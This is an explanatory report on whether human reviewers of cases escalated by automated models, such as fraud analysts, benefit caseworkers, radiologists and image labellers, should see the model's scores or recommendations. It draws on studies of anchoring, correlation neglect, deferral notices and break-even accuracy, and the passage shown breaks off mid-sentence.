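# Showing or hiding model scores from reviewers of escalated cases

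## What a reviewer of an escalated case can be shown

Many organisations let a statistical model decide their routine cases and have people decide the rest. Online shops do this with card payments, welfare agencies with benefit claims, and social media companies with posts that may break their rules. An escalated case is one that an automated system sends to a person instead of deciding it alone. The system's designers must choose whether that person, the reviewer, sees only the case or also sees some of the model's output.

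Suppose someone orders a laptop with a credit card, and the shop's fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.55, where 0 means certainly legitimate and 1 means certainly fraudulent. The shop's software approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores, and sends those in between, including this one, to an analyst. The analyst can look at the order, the delivery address and the card's history. The screen could also show the 0.55, the word "decline", a note that the model made no decision, or nothing from the model at all.

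### Scores, calibration and the review band

A score is the number a model gives a case, usually its estimate of the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Here the question is whether the payment is fraudulent. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 55% of payments scored 0.55 turn out to be fraudulent.

Some scores in daily use can't be read as probabilities. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studies a large online merchant whose fraud model scores payments from 0 to 1000. The merchant's software approves payments under 500 (82.1% of them) and declines those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review those in between. Only 15% of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, so an analyst who read a score of 550 as a 55% chance of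 fraud would probably overestimate the risk by a factor of three or more.

The two cut-offs, 500 and 617, are called thresholds, and the range of scores between them is called the review band. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, explain why the band usually sits in the middle of the scale. If a calibrated score is p, a system that always picks the more likely answer will be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is 45% at a score of 0.55 and 5% at 0.95. A reviewer who never made mistakes would remove all of that error, so a shop that can review only a fixed number of payments should choose those with scores closest to 0.5.

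This assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. If a missed fraud costs three times as much as a wrongly declined sale, reviews are worth most at a score of 0.25, where the expected cost of approving (0.25 × 3) equals that of declining (0.75 × 1). Muric and Minton also assume a perfect reviewer, which keeps the mathematics simple. Real reviewers make mistakes, and how many they make may depend on what the screen shows them.

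How wide to make the band of scores sent to people depends largely on staffing. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model to separate pictures of animals from empty ones taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best overall accuracy within a limit on human workload, and settled on sending 1% of the pictures to people. They estimated that this would take about 3 hours of human work a month instead of 302. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures the system kept and 57.7% of those it passed on, which is not much better than chance.

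*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a prototype for finding surface defects in factories, acted alone only when its confidence was 0.90 or more, and sent 237 of 270 test cases to people. Many of its answers with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90 were also correct, which suggests that its confidence scores were too low. A reviewer who saw those scores would have doubted the model more than its record justified.

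Confidence differs from the score: it is the model's estimate of the chance that its recommendation (the answer or action it proposes) is right. A payment with a calibrated score of 0.10 would carry the recommendation "approve" with 90% confidence. Some systems compute confidence separately. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers language models that moderate online content, uses a second model to estimate the chance that the first has answered correctly, and sends the case to a person when that chance falls below a threshold.

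Some models' confidence scores are more reliable than others'. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model's high-confidence decisions were consistently more accurate than its decisions overall. Another model's confidence scores poorly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, even on a test where the model looked competitive on a standard measure of probability error.

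### Why the case reached a person

The most familiar reason for escalation is a doubtful score, such as 0.55 for a payment that might be fraudulent. The training data may include thousands of similar payments, about half of them fraudulent, or it may include almost none, in which case the score is based on very little evidence.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs about a medical version of this distinction. The survey concerned AI systems that prescribe on their own and hand over cases when their confidence is low. When the case itself was ambiguous, with several reasonable treatments, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options with confidence figures, and 15.3% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. When the system had seen too few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the summary and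 46.9% wanted the data with no recommendation. Most respondents came from a single hospital system, and what clinicians prefer to see may not be what helps them prescribe well. Still, many of them evidently thought the two situations called for different screens.

Sometimes a case goes to a person because the stakes are serious, even though the model's score leaves little doubt. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes a scheme, with illustrative thresholds, in which scores from 0.10 to 0.60 get a light check and scores from 0.60 to 0.95 open a case. Scores of 0.95 or above go quickly to staff who decide whether to file a suspicious-transaction report. If those top scores are reliable, hiding one withholds far more information than hiding a score of 0.55.

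Appeals differ from other escalated cases. Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a bank whose software sets credit limits (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). No person looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The safeguards in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* include human intervention and a way to contest decisions. On appeal, the score may lie anywhere on the scale, and is often far from the middle, because the system decided the case without referring it to a person. The reviewer already knows the outcome because the customer is complaining about it, so a designer can hide little more than the score.

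Finally, a case may be chosen at random. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*, a manual page for Amazon's image-analysis service, describes one setting that sends low-confidence results to reviewers and another that sends a random percentage of all results, to audit the model. A random case will usually be ordinary, with an unremarkable score. The reviewer is there to check the model, which is a strong reason to hide the model's answer from them.

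The same queue can contain cases escalated for different reasons. In the data that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, 6.2% of payments had scores outside the review band and had reached analysts through the merchant's hand-written rules. An analyst who could not see the scores could not tell these payments from the rest.

### The options, from least to most revealing

For the laptop payment, with 0.5 as the dividing line between approving and declining, the main options might look like this.

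| Display | What the analyst sees from the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind review) | No output; only the order, the address and the card's history |
| Deferral notice | "The model has left this payment to you." |
| Evidence without a verdict | "New delivery address. Card first used an hour ago." |
| Coarsened score | "Fraud risk: medium" |
| Recommendation | "Decline" |
| Recommendation with confidence | "Decline. Confidence: 55%" |

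In blind review, the reviewer sees the case but not the model's score or recommendation. A deferral notice is a message that the model has left the case to the reviewer, and it may omit the model's answer. A coarsened score is one reduced to a few categories. In judge-first review, the reviewer records a first judgment before seeing the notice or score.

The ranking is rough because some displays can be combined and others reveal more than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues varied the deferral notice and the recommendation independently. Participants saw no message, the notice "AI model deferred", the prediction "AI model predicts no animal present", or both in one line.

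The evidence shown to a reviewer can indicate what the model recommends. The explanations that Amarasinghe and colleagues tested listed the six facts that most affected the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. An analyst who sees five red lines and one green one can guess the recommendation. To hide it, a designer would have to drop the colours, and probably also look at how the software picks the facts.

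The effect of a coarsened score on a reviewer depends largely on where the cutoffs are. "Medium" adds little to a deferral notice if every case in the queue is medium. A two-way split at 0.5 would put the laptop payment in the upper half, which amounts to recommending that the reviewer decline it.

A recommendation reflects the designer's view of costs. If missed fraud costs three times as much as a lost sale, the system should recommend "decline" when the estimated probability of fraud is 0.30 as well as when it is 0.95. An analyst who sees only that word cannot tell a weak suspicion from a near certainty.

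### What arrival alone gives away

Hiding a model's score from reviewers rarely hides it completely. If analysts know that they receive only payments scored between 0.4 and 0.6, they know each score to within 0.1 before they open the case. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who are told that a model has deferred a case to them infer that it is difficult and concentrate harder. Reviewers who know how cases are selected can infer the difficulty without being told about the deferral.

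Removing scores from a queue that is still sorted by them hides little, because a case's position can reveal roughly how it scored. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of candidate prints with the closest computer match at the top. The experimenters shuffled the lists, and a print's position still affected how long examiners spent on it.

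Reviewers also respond to how many of the cases they see are positive. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, forensic trainees and novices judged whether pairs of prints matched. When 90% of the pairs matched, both groups wrongly declared more matches and missed fewer true ones than when half matched. A fraud analyst whose queue is mostly fraud may likewise flag more legitimate cases and miss less fraud, even without seeing a score.

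One remedy is to mix randomly selected cases into the queue. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and requests from a random control group. DWP doesn't give them a risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral.

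DWP says the model is around three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk. Mixing random requests with high-risk ones makes a request's presence in the queue weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose, hypothetically, that 4% of ordinary requests and 12% of high-risk ones are fraudulent. A request in a queue with equal numbers of each then has an 8% chance of being fraudulent, which is still higher than the 4% for ordinary requests but lower than the 12% in a queue of only high-risk ones. Mixing also means that staff spend time on requests the model had no reason to flag.

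### The case for each side

Showing the score can give analysts information they would not get from the order alone. A model may have learned from millions of earlier payments, including some patterns that no analyst could find by looking at a single order. A visible score may also save time, which matters when a customer is waiting and the queue is long. Finally, it can help analysts notice that the model has gone wrong. An analyst who keeps seeing high scores on plainly honest orders can report the problem. If the scores were hidden, analysts would not know about it until somebody compared their decisions with the scores.

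The argument for hiding the model's output is that the shop wants a second opinion, and gets one only if the analyst reaches it independently. An analyst who reads "decline" first may look for reasons to decline and then stop, or may spend only ten seconds on the payment because the work seems done. Anchoring also pulls people's judgments toward a number or answer they have already seen, by more than its information warrants. This does harm when the model is wrong, which happens most often in the cases that a review band around the midpoint collects. Blind decisions also make better records. DWP's threefold figure rests on staff decisions about the two groups of requests. If staff had seen the risk ratings, the ratings might have caused part of the difference.

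Existing rules leave designers a good deal of freedom in what to show reviewers. For human involvement to count as meaningful, the ICO guidance requires reviewers who can change the outcome, are trained in the system's outputs and limitations, and take the relevant data into account, but it does not specify a display.

Fingerprint laboratories have faced a similar choice for years about whether to show a second examiner the first one's conclusion. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012), from an American working group on fingerprint analysis, calls for withholding the conclusion, known as blind verification, in complex cases and suggests it for random quality checks. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from a US forensic standards organisation, describes blind verification as costly and says it is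 unclear whether it produces more accurate results than open verification. It also says that nobody had yet published a complete and well-designed study of the costs and benefits.

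## When a score helps a reviewer and when it misleads

An analyst who sees the laptop payment's score of 0.55 has to combine it with whatever else she learns about the order. Probability theory gives a correct way to do this, and it also limits how much the score can help her.

### The ideal use of a score

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of fraud are the probability of fraud divided by the probability that the payment is legitimate, so a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and a score of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio of how often it turns up in fraudulent payments to how often it turns up in legitimate ones. Suppose the analyst phones the customer and nobody answers. If that happens with 40% of fraudulent payments and 20% of legitimate ones, the unanswered call favours fraud by 2 to 1. By Bayes' theorem,

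odds of fraud = odds from the score × strength of the analyst's own evidence

| Score | Odds from the score | Odds after the unanswered call | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 89% |

If fraud and honesty were equally likely to begin with, the call alone would put the probability of fraud at 67%. A score of 0.55 would raise it only to 71%.

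The formula requires the call's outcome and the score to be independent given whether the payment is fraudulent. Among fraudulent payments, unanswered calls must be equally common at every score, and the same must hold among legitimate ones. The score must also be calibrated, so that 550 means a 55% chance of fraud. If 550 at the online merchant described earlier actually means a 15% chance, an unanswered call raises the chance to 26%, but an analyst who reads 550 as 55% will arrive at 71% and probably decline the sale.

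Two independent opinions together can be much stronger evidence than either alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, and flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

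Scores from a narrow review band should seldom change a decision. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the odds of fraud range from 1 to 1.5 to 1.5 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the analyst should decline whenever fraud is more likely than not, so no score in this band can outweigh evidence stronger than 1.5 to 1. After the unanswered call, even a score of 0.4 leaves the probability of fraud at 57%. The score should decide a payment only when the analyst is otherwise nearly undecided, and at best it then raises the chance of being right from 40% to 60%. In a band from 0.2 to 0.8, a score can outweigh any evidence weaker than 4 to 1, so hiding it does much more harm.

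If a missed fraud costs three times as much as a lost sale, the analyst should decline a payment when the odds of fraud exceed 1 to 3. An analyst who can't see the score but knows that about half the queue is fraudulent would therefore approve a payment only if the evidence favors honesty by more than 3 to 1. An analyst who sees the score would require more than 2 to 1 at a score of 0.4 and more than 4.5 to 1 at 0.6. If the evidence is weaker than 2 to 1 or stronger than 4.5 to 1, the decision is the same for any score between 0.4 and 0.6.

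### When the reviewer and the model use the same facts

The phone call was a convenient example because the fraud model had no data on it. But the score usually already reflects much of what an analyst looks at, such as the delivery address and the card's history. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she counts those facts twice. Economists call this correlation neglect.

It can reverse a decision. Suppose fraud and honesty start out equally likely, and the order has a new delivery address, which favours fraud by 3 to 1. The analyst and the model both use this fact. The model also uses data on the customer's device, which favour honesty by 1.5 to 1, so the odds of fraud are 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, which gives a score of 0.67. The analyst has also had a reassuring phone call, which favours honesty by 4 to 1.

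Without the score, the reviewer gets odds of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, a 43% chance of fraud, and approves the payment. The model's only extra information is a sign of honesty, which divides the odds by 1.5. Counting every fact once gives 3 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.5, or 33%, so the score should make her more comfortable with approving. But if she multiplies the score's odds by her own, she counts the factor of 3 twice, gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, or 60%, and declines the payment.

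Amin and colleagues measure the shared part with an overlap coefficient, the fraction of the model's pieces of evidence that the person already has. If a model uses ten equally informative facts and the analyst knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. Their main results concern people who estimate a quantity and want a small squared error. Let P be the precision of what the person knows without the model (one divided by the variance of the error), A the precision of the model's estimate, and λ the overlap. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

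1/(P + A) + 2λA/(P + A)²

Without the model, the error is 1/P, so the model helps exactly when A is greater than (2λ − 1)P. If the overlap λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any informative model helps. If it is above one half, a weak model makes the person's estimate less accurate. For example, with an overlap of 0.9 and a model a quarter as precise as the person, the squared error rises by about 9%. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse by seeing the model's estimate. If A is above a second, higher threshold, the model alone does better than the person does with its help.

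This matters for escalated cases because the model's score is not very informative for cases in a review band. If the result holds for groups of cases as well as whole tasks, a reviewer who has most of the same facts as the model would do better on these cases without the score.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for yes-or-no questions that adds a second feature of the reviewer, the weight β she gives the model. Full trust is β = 1. If she ignores the overlap entirely, a weak model can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, which is one half at full trust and three quarters at half trust. A reviewer who trusts the model less still double counts, but her mistake is smaller.

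Kong and colleagues then estimated both features from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an answer from one of two language models. In 2,199 such pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The workers gave the models' answers a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. They took at least some account of overlap, but Kong and colleagues could not tell from the data how well they did so, and there was little overlap (0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b). The ideal user in this calculation knows how often the model gets each question right. The workers could not see this, which may explain some of their apparent distrust.

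In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities for various conditions. Five specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the system's, but did not improve their average accuracy. The probabilities made them more accurate when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the scale.

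To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists combined the system's probability with what they saw in the X-ray. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, and gave the system's probability too little weight. The estimated weight was 0.26, where 1 is correct. The weight is an exponent on the strength of the evidence, so evidence of 4 to 1 counts as about 1.4 to 1.

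People who give a system too little weight could still do worse after seeing its output if they adjust their estimates in the wrong direction, because the low weight only makes that error smaller. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients and the system reports 30%. Taken as new evidence, that favours the condition by almost 4 to 1. But the radiologist may already have noticed the shadow that led to the 30%. If the system detects the same shadow and still reports only 30%, that may be a reason for her to lower her estimate. In the experiment, probabilities between 20% and 60% led radiologists to raise their estimates on average, when correct use would have lowered them.

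These radiologists read all kinds of cases, including ones that no deferral system would have sent them. The middle of the scale, where showing the probabilities did harm, is still the nearest equivalent to a review band around 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist who does.

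One remedy is to train models on information that people aren't already using, as Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025). A fraud team could similarly give analysts a score built only from device data and other facts missing from their screens. The score would probably be less accurate by itself, but analysts could combine it with their own evidence at less risk of counting anything twice. This would not prevent every kind of misuse. In a separate experiment, Moehring found that fact-checkers underused AI scores mainly because they overrated their own evidence.

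### Break-even accuracy

A designer can also judge a display by its results, without knowing how reviewers reason. Suppose that reviewers judge comparable cases blind and with the model's output. Let q be the model's accuracy on escalated cases. Let G be the gain in the reviewers' accuracy on cases the model gets right, and L the loss on cases it gets wrong. Then

change in accuracy = q × G − (1 − q) × L

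This is an accounting identity, so it holds whether reviewers are careful, lazy or biased. Part of L comes from over-reliance, where reviewers follow the model when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. Under-reliance, where reviewers fail to use the model's output when it is right, keeps G small.

Showing the output breaks even when qG = (1 − q)L, which gives

break-even q = L/(G + L)

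If the gain and the loss are equal, the model has to be right on more than half of the escalated cases for showing the score to help. If the loss is twice the gain, it has to be right on more than two thirds. Consider a reviewer who always copies the model but would be right 80% of the time without seeing the score, whether or not the model is right. Copying gains her 20 percentage points on cases the model gets right and loses her 80 on cases it gets wrong, so she breaks even when the model's accuracy is 80%, the same as her own.

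The model accuracy used in the formula must be measured on the escalated cases. Suppose that showing the Serengeti camera system's answer raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when the answer is right and lowers it by 15 when the answer is wrong. Reviewers' accuracy would rise by about 9.5 points on the pictures the system kept, where it was right 97.8% of the time, but fall by about 0.6 points on those it passed on to people, where it was right 57.7% of the time. A display that helps reviewers in a trial on ordinary cases could therefore do harm in the review queue.

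A calibrated model that escalates cases scored between 0.4 and 0.6 is right on 50% to 60% of them. Showing its output can therefore raise reviewers' accuracy only if the accuracy they lose on cases the model gets wrong is less than 1.5 times what they gain on cases it gets right. Reviewers' accuracy without the output limits both the gain and the loss. If they already get 90% of the model's correct cases right, they can gain at most 10 percentage points on those cases, however good the display.

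The identity weights all errors equally. If a missed fraud costs more than a lost sale, the designer should do the same calculation using the cost of errors instead of accuracy.

### Do people anchor on scores?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 guessed that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Any influence was a mistake because the wheel had nothing to do with the question. It is much harder to say when a model's score influences a reviewer too much, because the score does contain information about the case.

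Two online experiments used COMPAS, software that many American state courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the first, 225 people read descriptions of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. People who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for people who saw the COMPAS score, a difference that could easily be chance. A third group, which saw the score and a warning about possible bias against minorities, was right 53.5% of the time. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time, so copying its predictions would have been about 11 points more accurate than judging without the score.

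In the second experiment, one group saw each defendant's score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Participants' own risk scores for the same defendants averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The experimenters concluded that the altered scores had acted as anchors.

The altered scores clearly caused the difference. That doesn't establish that people moved too far, because participants had no reason to suspect the alteration, and someone who took the score for a real COMPAS result should have moved towards it. The first experiment suggests that people got too little from COMPAS. The second had no group without a score, so it can't show how far the scores moved each group's answers.

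Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) defined anchoring more exactly in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. In their version of the odds formula, each source of evidence has an exponent. The correct exponent for the AI's answer is 1, and an anchored person gives it a larger one. With an exponent of 2, evidence of 4 to 1 would count as 16 to 1.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure, but its accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. They also reversed eight of the AI's correct answers among the 36 test questions, so the predictions shown were right only 58.3% of the time. The researchers varied how long people had for each question. On the reversed questions, participants disagreed with the AI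 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that time helps people move away from an anchor, though the estimated effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

The second experiment had 479 participants. They could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, including weekly study hours. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per question. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions and had different time rules. One of these groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same time limits and also saw the confidence labeled "low" or "high".

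The unaided group was right 61.9% of the time, the AI about 60%, and the four assisted groups between 61.0% and 61.9%. But the groups differed widely on questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The unaided group was right on 61.8% of these, while people who had the same 25 seconds and saw the AI's answer were right on 37.5%. The group that also saw a confidence label was right on 43.8%, though the label may not explain the whole gain because this group's time rule also differed from most of the others'. If an AI is right on 60% of questions and showing its answers leaves people's overall accuracy unchanged, their average gain in accuracy on the questions it gets right must be about two thirds of their average loss on the questions it gets wrong.

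Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling any of this a bias. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had set up the training to match. People who believed them were using the information they had. They could have avoided every loss from the AI's wrong answers only by ignoring it completely, which would have meant giving up the gains from its correct ones. Collins also points out that one can't tell from disagreement with the AI whether someone started from its answer and adjusted, or followed it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

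The odds formula supports him. If an AI is right 85% of the time, a person should follow it unless their own evidence for the other answer is stronger than 5.7 to 1. The answers displayed in the first experiment were right only 58.3% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 1.4 to 1. A participant who assumed 85% accuracy could behave sensibly and still look badly anchored to an observer who knew the accuracy was 58.3%.

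A reviewer who hears that the Serengeti system is right on 97.8% of its pictures might give its answer odds of 44 to 1 on an escalated picture, when the correct odds are 1.4 to 1. She needs the accuracy figure for escalated pictures. If she knows that figure and still follows the model too closely, a better figure won't help, but hiding or delaying the model's answer might.

Collins thinks that people usually adjust a model's estimates too much. He reanalysed an experiment in which some participants could change ten of a model's estimates, and found that their changes made the estimates worse. The weights of about a quarter in ChatBench and among the radiologists also suggest too much adjustment, since anchoring, as Rastogi and colleagues define it, would require weights above 1. On this evidence, people don't usually give the model too much weight, at least on average and on unselected cases.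 This is only slightly reassuring about escalated cases, where reviewers should give the model little weight and where seeing its output made the radiologists do worse.

### Telling anchoring from sensible updating

To show that reviewers anchor, an experimenter must work out what a sensible reviewer would have concluded from the same information. This requires judgments of the cases made without the score, preferably as probabilities, since "approve" could mean 51% or 99%. In one design used by Agarwal and colleagues, each radiologist read the same X-rays with and without the AI system's output, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. In another, radiologists always read the X-ray without the output first, then with it. They couldn't remember an answer they hadn't yet seen, but this design mixes the effect of seeing the output with the effect of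 reading an X-ray twice.

Participants also need a truthful account of how accurate the model is on the cases in front of them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. About half learned the AI's overall accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The rest learned neither. In both groups, people revised their judgments most when the AI contradicted one they had been almost sure of.

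Simply applying the odds formula gives the opposite pattern. Advice worth 4 to 1 should move a person who starts at 50% to 80%, but a person who starts at 5% only to 17%. The participants might still have been sensible if they took a sharp disagreement as a sign that their first judgment had been careless. Kovach and colleagues note that there is no single correct answer to compare the participants' answers with unless we make assumptions about how people think the advice arises.

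How much a reviewer should adjust their judgment to a model's score depends on the model's accuracy and on how much evidence the reviewer and the model share. The experimenter can estimate this overlap from judgments made without seeing the score, the model's scores and the correct answers for the same cases. Without that estimate, a reviewer who sensibly discounts a redundant score looks stubborn, and one who counts the same evidence twice may look well calibrated.

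Some common measures hide these differences. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on anchoring among pathologists, describes the weight of advice, which is the distance a person's estimate moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. It cites 50% as generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. That makes sense when two people are about equally good at estimating a quantity such as a price, but it can be badly wrong for probabilities. A reviewer who starts at 67% on 2-to-1 evidence and then sees an independent score of 0.80 should move to 89%, which is past the score. Her weight of advice would be 167%, which looks like extreme anchoring even though she combined the evidence correctly.

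Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) use a different benchmark in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, one that can reveal under-reliance. They calculate how much a further fact would help an ideal decision-maker who already has a person's judgment. A large improvement means the person made poor use of that fact. When people judged without help whether videos were deepfakes, the most useful clue they failed to exploit was a flickering face, which the AI used well. Participants who saw the AI's prediction made better use of this clue, but much of its value remained unused.

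Varying the order of the information is a more direct test. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that an ideal reasoner reaches the same belief whichever piece of evidence comes first, because multiplying odds gives the same result in any order. An experimenter could show some reviewers the score before the case file and others the file before the score, giving both groups equal time and a chance to revise at the end. If the first group ended up closer to the score, at least one group must have used the information badly. The experimenter would still need the correct answers to learn which.

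## Telling reviewers that the model has passed the case to them

A deferral notice may change how a reviewer judges a case even when it hides the model's answer. Designers often ignore this when they estimate how well people and a model will do together. They take judgments that people made without any model, pick out the cases the system would have passed to a reviewer, and assume that people who had read the notice would have judged those cases the same way. Two experiments tested this assumption. In one, the notice made people better at spotting animals in photographs. In the other, clinicians who saw the notice missed more of the treatments their patients needed than when they worked without AI.

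### Photographs that the model deferred

For their experiment with the Serengeti camera system, Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants learned how the cameras and the AI system worked, then practised on ten pictures with the model's help. After that, they judged 80 pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The system had deferred all 80, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

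Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with only the notice, 20 with only the model's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers varied which pictures went with which display, so they could compare the displays on the same people and the same pictures.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Guessing would have given 50%, so these were hard pictures, and a gain of 3.5 points is fairly large compared with the 8.4 points by which unaided participants exceeded chance. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over pictures with and without the notice. The published averages imply about 56.5% for the prediction alone and 59% for both messages together. The notice therefore raised accuracy and the prediction lowered it, whether or not participants also saw the other message.

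### What the prediction did

Bondi and colleagues measured how often people followed the model by comparing how many participants agreed with it on each picture with and without the prediction on the screen. They call the difference conformity, and it averaged 8 percentage points. It was 11.6 points when participants had little confidence in their own judgment and 4.5 when they had a lot.

It makes sense to rely on a second opinion when unsure. But people tend to be unsure about the same pictures as the model, so they will be easy to sway on many of the pictures it defers.

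The extra agreement cost more than it gained. On pictures the model got right, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. On pictures it got wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The accounting identity from the previous section (change = q × G − (1 − q) × L) combines the two. The researchers had chosen the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which gives

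0.5 × 5.1 − 0.5 × 8.7 = −1.8 points

A real queue would look different. On all 1,297 pictures that the system deferred in the full test data, the model had the accuracy of 57.7% mentioned earlier. If the gain and the loss stayed the same, the net effect there would be

0.577 × 5.1 − 0.423 × 8.7 = −0.7 points

Showing the prediction would break even at a model accuracy of 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%.

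So the harm in practice might be less than half of what the experiment found, and a slightly better model would remove it. This assumes that the gain and the loss carry over from the 80 pictures to the whole queue, which they may not. The 80 contained equal numbers of animals found, animals missed, empty pictures recognised and false alarms. The mix in the queue is different, and people may be easier to mislead about some of these than about others. All 198 participants also judged the same 80 pictures, so having many participants doesn't make up for an unusual set of pictures.

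The gain of 5.1 and the loss of 8.7 also come from displays without the notice. When the notice accompanied a wrong prediction, participants performed roughly at chance instead of well below it, which suggests that the notice made them more wary. Overall, they still did about three points worse with both the notice and a prediction than with the notice alone.

Participants had some reason to trust the model because it had been right on nine of the ten practice pictures. A sensible person might have expected it to be right about 90% of the time, but it was right on 50% of the test pictures. Collins's objection to the student-grades experiment applies here too. Part of the damage may come from what people had learned about the model rather than from bias in how they used its answers.

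### Why wrong predictions did more damage

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the 8.7 is larger than the 5.1 because wrong predictions had more judgments left to change, which is a simpler explanation than people being especially drawn to wrong answers. When participants saw no message, they agreed with the model in 69.6% of judgments on pictures it got right, but in only 44.9% on pictures it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore change at most 30.4% of judgments, while a wrong one could change up to 55.1%.

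Dividing the observed changes by these limits gives almost the same rate for both, 17% (5.1/30.4) and 16% (8.7/55.1). Participants switched to the model's answer in about one in six of the judgments where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, whether the model was right or wrong.

This leads to a useful rule. A reviewer can gain from a prediction only on cases that the model gets right and she would get wrong, and can lose only on cases that she would get right and the model gets wrong. The first share minus the second always equals the model's accuracy minus hers. If she switches at the same rate s on both, and her accuracy without the prediction is A, then

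change in accuracy = s × (q − A)

Reviewers who can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones should therefore see its predictions only if it is more accurate than they are on the escalated cases. In the experiment, the model was right on 50% of the pictures and unaided participants on 58.4%, so showing its predictions was bound to make participants less accurate.

Some reviewers do worse than this rule suggests. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) had 108 people read short phrases from shoppers' descriptions and label whether the shopper wanted a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated labelling program suggested the right answer for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, gave another wrong ones, and abstained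 for a third.

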